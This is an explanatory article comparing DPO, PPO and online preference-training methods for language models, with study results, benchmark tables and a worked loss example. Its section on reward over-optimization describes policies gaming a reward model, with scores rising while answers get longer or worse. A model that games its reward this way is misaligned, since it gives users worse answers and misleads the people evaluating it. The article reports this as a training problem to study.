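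A second test compared GPT-J models trained with DPO and PPO to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging their summaries against ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

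The dialogue test had no working PPO baseline, because a public PPO model did no better than the base Pythia-2.8B. The researchers instead compared DPO with a method that samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO matched or beat this demanding baseline.

### Later results in favour of PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* after tuning PPO more carefully. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data with both methods and had GPT-4 compare the responses. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and 28% were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives PPO 56%.

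The largest gaps were in programming. The table shows the share of APPS problems that Code Llama 34B solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO with small batches | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| PPO after tuning | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

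Tuned PPO more than doubled the supervised model's score on the hardest problems, but raised it by only about 15% on the easiest. With small batches, PPO did far worse than no reinforcement learning, and a team that stopped there would have concluded that DPO was much better. Xu and colleagues fixed this by using larger batches, rescaling PPO's estimates of which tokens did better than expected, and slowly updating the reference model during training.

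These programming results are weak evidence about preferences. PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, so it involved no reward model or human comparisons. For DPO, the researchers sampled programs from the base model and used the dataset's own solution as the preferred response whenever all the samples failed, so the model trained partly on programs unlike its own. With the smaller Code Llama 7B, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning.

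### A response the labels never mention

Xu and colleagues use an example with three responses to explain DPO's weakness. Suppose the student's question has a polite answer A, a curt answer B and a string of nonsense C. The only label prefers A to B. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. If the policy's probabilities for A and B are $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

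$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

Any policy with $b = 0$ minimizes this loss, including one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. The best RLHF policy can't write C at all, because it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a finite factor, and the reference model gives C a probability of 0.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so suppose instead that the reference model writes C 2% of the time.

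| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy that mostly writes A | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Policy that mostly writes C | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 3.27 |

Both trained policies have the same DPO loss, although one mostly writes nonsense. The KL penalty in RLHF favours the other, which mostly writes A. If the reward model scores A and C equally and B much lower, that policy is the best one for RLHF.

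RLHF avoids the nonsense policy here only if the reward model scores C roughly correctly, and C is missing from the reward model's training data too. With $\beta = 0.1$, the nonsense policy would be the best one if the reward model scored C 0.54 above A. With $\beta = 1$, it would have to score C 5.4 above A.

The example proves that the DPO loss permits this outcome, but doesn't show that training will lead to it. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the labels covered only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the labelled pairs from 11% to 23%. The reward model made similar mistakes, but the KL penalty kept them from carrying over to the policy trained with PPO.

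New samples reduce this problem, as they do likelihood displacement, because C starts to appear in the labelled pairs. Raheja and Pochhi describe a cheaper method, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and uses new responses only to estimate the KL divergence. Those responses don't need labels, and the added KL penalty would favour the policy that mostly writes A.

### Safety with stored and new responses

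In another experiment, Xu and colleagues tried several ways to bring DPO's training data closer to the policy. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They counted the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The helpfulness scores in the table are relative to Beaver, a public model from the dataset's creators.

| Llama 2 7B after | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
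|---|---|---|
| General supervised fine-tuning | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuning on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on new responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Fine-tuning on safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

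In each round of DPO, the latest policy generated new responses and a learned reward model labelled them. Two rounds of training on these responses raised the safety rate to 99.7%, closing the whole safety gap, but the resulting model was much less helpful than the PPO models.

Removing pairs in which both responses were safe also made the model safer but less helpful. Only those pairs were labelled for helpfulness, so without them the policy had no direct training on helpfulness, the finer of the two distinctions. Filtering out similar pairs, which preserved refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, can therefore remove the preferences that a team wants to teach.

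### Why new responses help

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the responses. They trained 770-million-parameter T5 models with the IPO loss, either on stored pairs of responses or on pairs generated by the current policy. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, and a smaller preference model trained on its labels judged the current policy's pairs.

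Online training generally gave better policies than offline training at the same KL divergence on all four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The researchers tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so unequal tuning can't explain why the online policies did better.

A wider range of responses didn't explain most of online training's advantage over offline training. Tang and colleagues trained a new policy on all the pairs from an online run, in shuffled order. Outside the Chatbot Arena data, this did little better than training on the original pairs, even though the new policy saw the same pairs as the online one. Pairs written by a much stronger policy didn't help. The most useful stored pairs included at least one response from the starting policy, which supports the original DPO recipe of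 sampling from the reference model.

The online policies ranked less than half of the stored pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for the offline policies, but wrote better responses. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy writes. The experiments used T5 models, which are small and old by current standards, but the gap between online and offline policies narrowed only slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters.

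Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that generating new responses during training helps most when the model rarely writes good ones at the start. In one test, shorter responses ranked higher, so the best ones were much shorter than those the reference model usually wrote. PPO improved faster when it trained on more recently generated responses, and online DPO did better than both offline DPO and PPO. In another test, responses of about average length ranked highest, and the reference model already wrote these often. Here, it made almost no difference how recently the responses were generated, and the methods performed similarly.

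Many slight preferences may resemble the average-length test. If a model often writes two versions of a polite draft, stored pairs may be enough to teach it which version people slightly prefer. It is more likely to need new responses to learn a tone it almost never produces.

### How much of the gap online DPO closes

The most informative recent comparison is *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on real user prompts. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses for both DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method without a value model. Even offline DPO used the model's own responses, generated before training, so it differed from online DPO mainly in how old the responses were.

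The researchers also tried an intermediate version, which replaced the response-generating copy of the policy once every 10 updates. The table shows scores from two automatic judges on two chat benchmarks, and Math500 accuracy for models trained separately on maths problems with checkable answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena Hard, GPT-4o | Math500 |
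|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four chat columns. In the fourth, it closed about three quarters of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO. On maths, the difference between the two was within the margin of error, and replacing the copy only every 100 updates worked just as well, with a score of 58.9. Slightly stale responses can therefore be good enough, so the policy can generate them in large parallel batches.

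DPO used the reward model's scores only to pick the best and worst response to each prompt, while GRPO trained on the scores themselves. If RLHF benefited greatly from measuring how much better one response is than another, GRPO should have had a clear advantage in chat.

In the older dialogue test by Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO closed less of the gap between DPO and PPO. A reward model not used in training gave DPO an average score of 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so training on new responses closed about 63% of the gap. When GPT-4 compared PPO with iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of the comparisons, iterative DPO won 28% and 36% were ties.

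Some researchers are trying to narrow the gap without repeated sampling. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) trains an explicit preference model on the stored pairs, then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities instead of labels that only name a winner. Two pairs with estimated probabilities of 55% and 95% can then affect the policy differently, even if each pair originally had one label.

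### Data, reward models and algorithms

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares the effect of the algorithm with the effects of the data and the reward model. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. The next table shows the average scores, then PPO's lead over DPO in four skills.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | Following instructions |
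|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.6 |

PPO averaged higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. It led consistently in coding, but its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. The volunteers who labelled those conversations often seem to have preferred unsafe answers, and PPO reproduced that preference less than DPO did. On Anthropic's dialogues, the average scores were nearly equal, even though GPT-4 had clearly preferred PPO's responses when Xu and colleagues ran their test on data from the same source.

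The choice of data had a much larger effect. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on which of 14 datasets was used. With UltraFeedback's responses, pairs based on one overall rating gave 60.3 and pairs based on the average of several ratings for separate qualities gave 61.0, a difference as large as the one between PPO and DPO.

A larger reward model helped PPO mainly with maths. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's score on GSM8k, a set of maths word problems, from 53 to 58, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. PPO could also train on prompts without preference labels. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8k's training set, its GSM8k score rose to 62.

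The results were less consistent on Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Adding more maths and code prompts to the run with the larger reward model cut PPO's average to 58.9, well below DPO's.

Better data is likely to help more than switching to another variant of DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave each variant the same supervised starting point and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. After tuning, the alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse. Results depended mainly on whether a loss compares the two responses, as DPO, IPO and SimPO do, or scores each one separately. The differences appeared mostly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model.

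### Reward over-optimization

Training against a reward model can lead to over-optimization, in which the policy's score keeps rising while its responses get worse. The KL penalty is meant to limit this. Long or needlessly complicated answers are common signs of over-optimization.

Tang and colleagues found that, in online training, the preference model that labelled the policy's responses became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original pairs. As KL divergence increased, the policy's quality, as measured by a larger preference model, rose and then fell.

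Offline training followed the same pattern, with a lower peak. DPO can therefore still over-optimize without a reward model, by fitting the peculiarities of a fixed dataset too closely.

It is hard to know when to stop PPO training because scores on different tests peak at different points. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that with further training, scores kept rising on AlpacaEval, where a language model is the judge, but fell on GSM8k and on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions. The larger reward model was more robust and worked well with a weaker KL penalty.

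Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted reward scores for answer length when they chose which version of each chat model to keep. This made them less likely to choose a version that merely wrote longer answers, but it didn't remove the bias toward length during training.

### What win rates miss

Win rates, like ranking accuracy, don't measure how much better one answer is than the other. If one model phrases 60 out of 100 answers slightly better and the other avoids serious errors in the remaining 40, the first model has a 60% win rate.

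Automatic judges introduce their own biases. In a study by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness, but 47% when it was asked only which summary covered the important points better. Without the mention of conciseness, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, which put PPO ahead.

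In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, the ranking of online DPO and GRPO on Arena Hard also depended on which model was the judge. Online DPO scored 3.7 points higher than GRPO with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but 3.9 points lower with GPT-4o. On AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, the online DPO model's scores under the two judges differed by 23 points.

Human judges are also less reliable when two responses are close in quality. In the summarization study, people agreed 65% of the time when comparing DPO's best summaries with PPO's. They agreed 87% of the time when the PPO summaries were generated at a high temperature, which made them much worse. Human judgments are therefore noisiest in the comparisons needed to tell whether a method has learned a slight preference.

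The results by skill in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* give some indirect evidence about sensitivity to fine-grained preferences. Preference training mostly improved truthfulness and instruction following and barely changed factual knowledge, which suggests that it teaches style more readily than facts. PPO beat DPO by an average of only 0.1 points in instruction following. It scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, but that benchmark relies on an automatic judge. PPO's most consistent advantage was in coding, where correctness matters more than subtle differences in tone.

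Small differences are even harder to interpret because a lead of a few points may reflect which method was tuned more. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's $\beta$, Xu and colleagues put most of their effort into PPO, and the Tülu 3 developers judged PPO after little tuning.

### How developers combine the methods

Developers often use both DPO and reinforcement learning to train the same model, for different purposes. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from checking the model's answers. Tülu 3 went through the same sequence a year earlier.

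This arrangement uses DPO for preferences, where its lower memory and compute needs matter and PPO performs only slightly better. It uses reinforcement learning for tasks where a check can replace a learned reward model, which reduces the risk of over-optimization. The arrangement isn't RLHF as defined here because the reward in the last stage doesn't come from preference labels.

Meta's procedure for Llama 3 was closer to iterative DPO. Over six rounds, Meta collected new preference labels on responses from its latest models, then ran supervised fine-tuning and DPO again. This kept the DPO data fairly close to the current policy without requiring Meta to generate responses during training.

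A single reinforcement learning run can use both a reward model trained on preferences and an answer checker. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO on batches that mixed chat prompts, scored by a reward model, with maths problems, scored by a checker. Training on both gave better average results than training on either alone, and higher chat scores than training on chat alone.
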